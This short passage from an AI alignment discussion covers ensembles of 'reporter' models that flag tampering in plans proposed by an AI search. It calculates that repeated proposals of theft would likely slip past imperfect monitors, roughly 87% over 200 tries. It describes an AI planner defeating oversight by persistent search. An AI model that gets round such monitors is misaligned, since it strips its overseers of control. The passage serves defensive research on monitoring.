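Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. If a predictor may compute state on demand, the group should include reporters that question the predictor as well as ones that read its activations. Checking only the plan that the search selects would take little compute, but rejecting a plan and letting the search continue is risky. Suppose the reporters together miss one theft in a hundred, and the search proposes 200 different thefts in turn. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one theft gets through is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. A rejected plan is therefore a reason to stop and examine the search before it proposes another.
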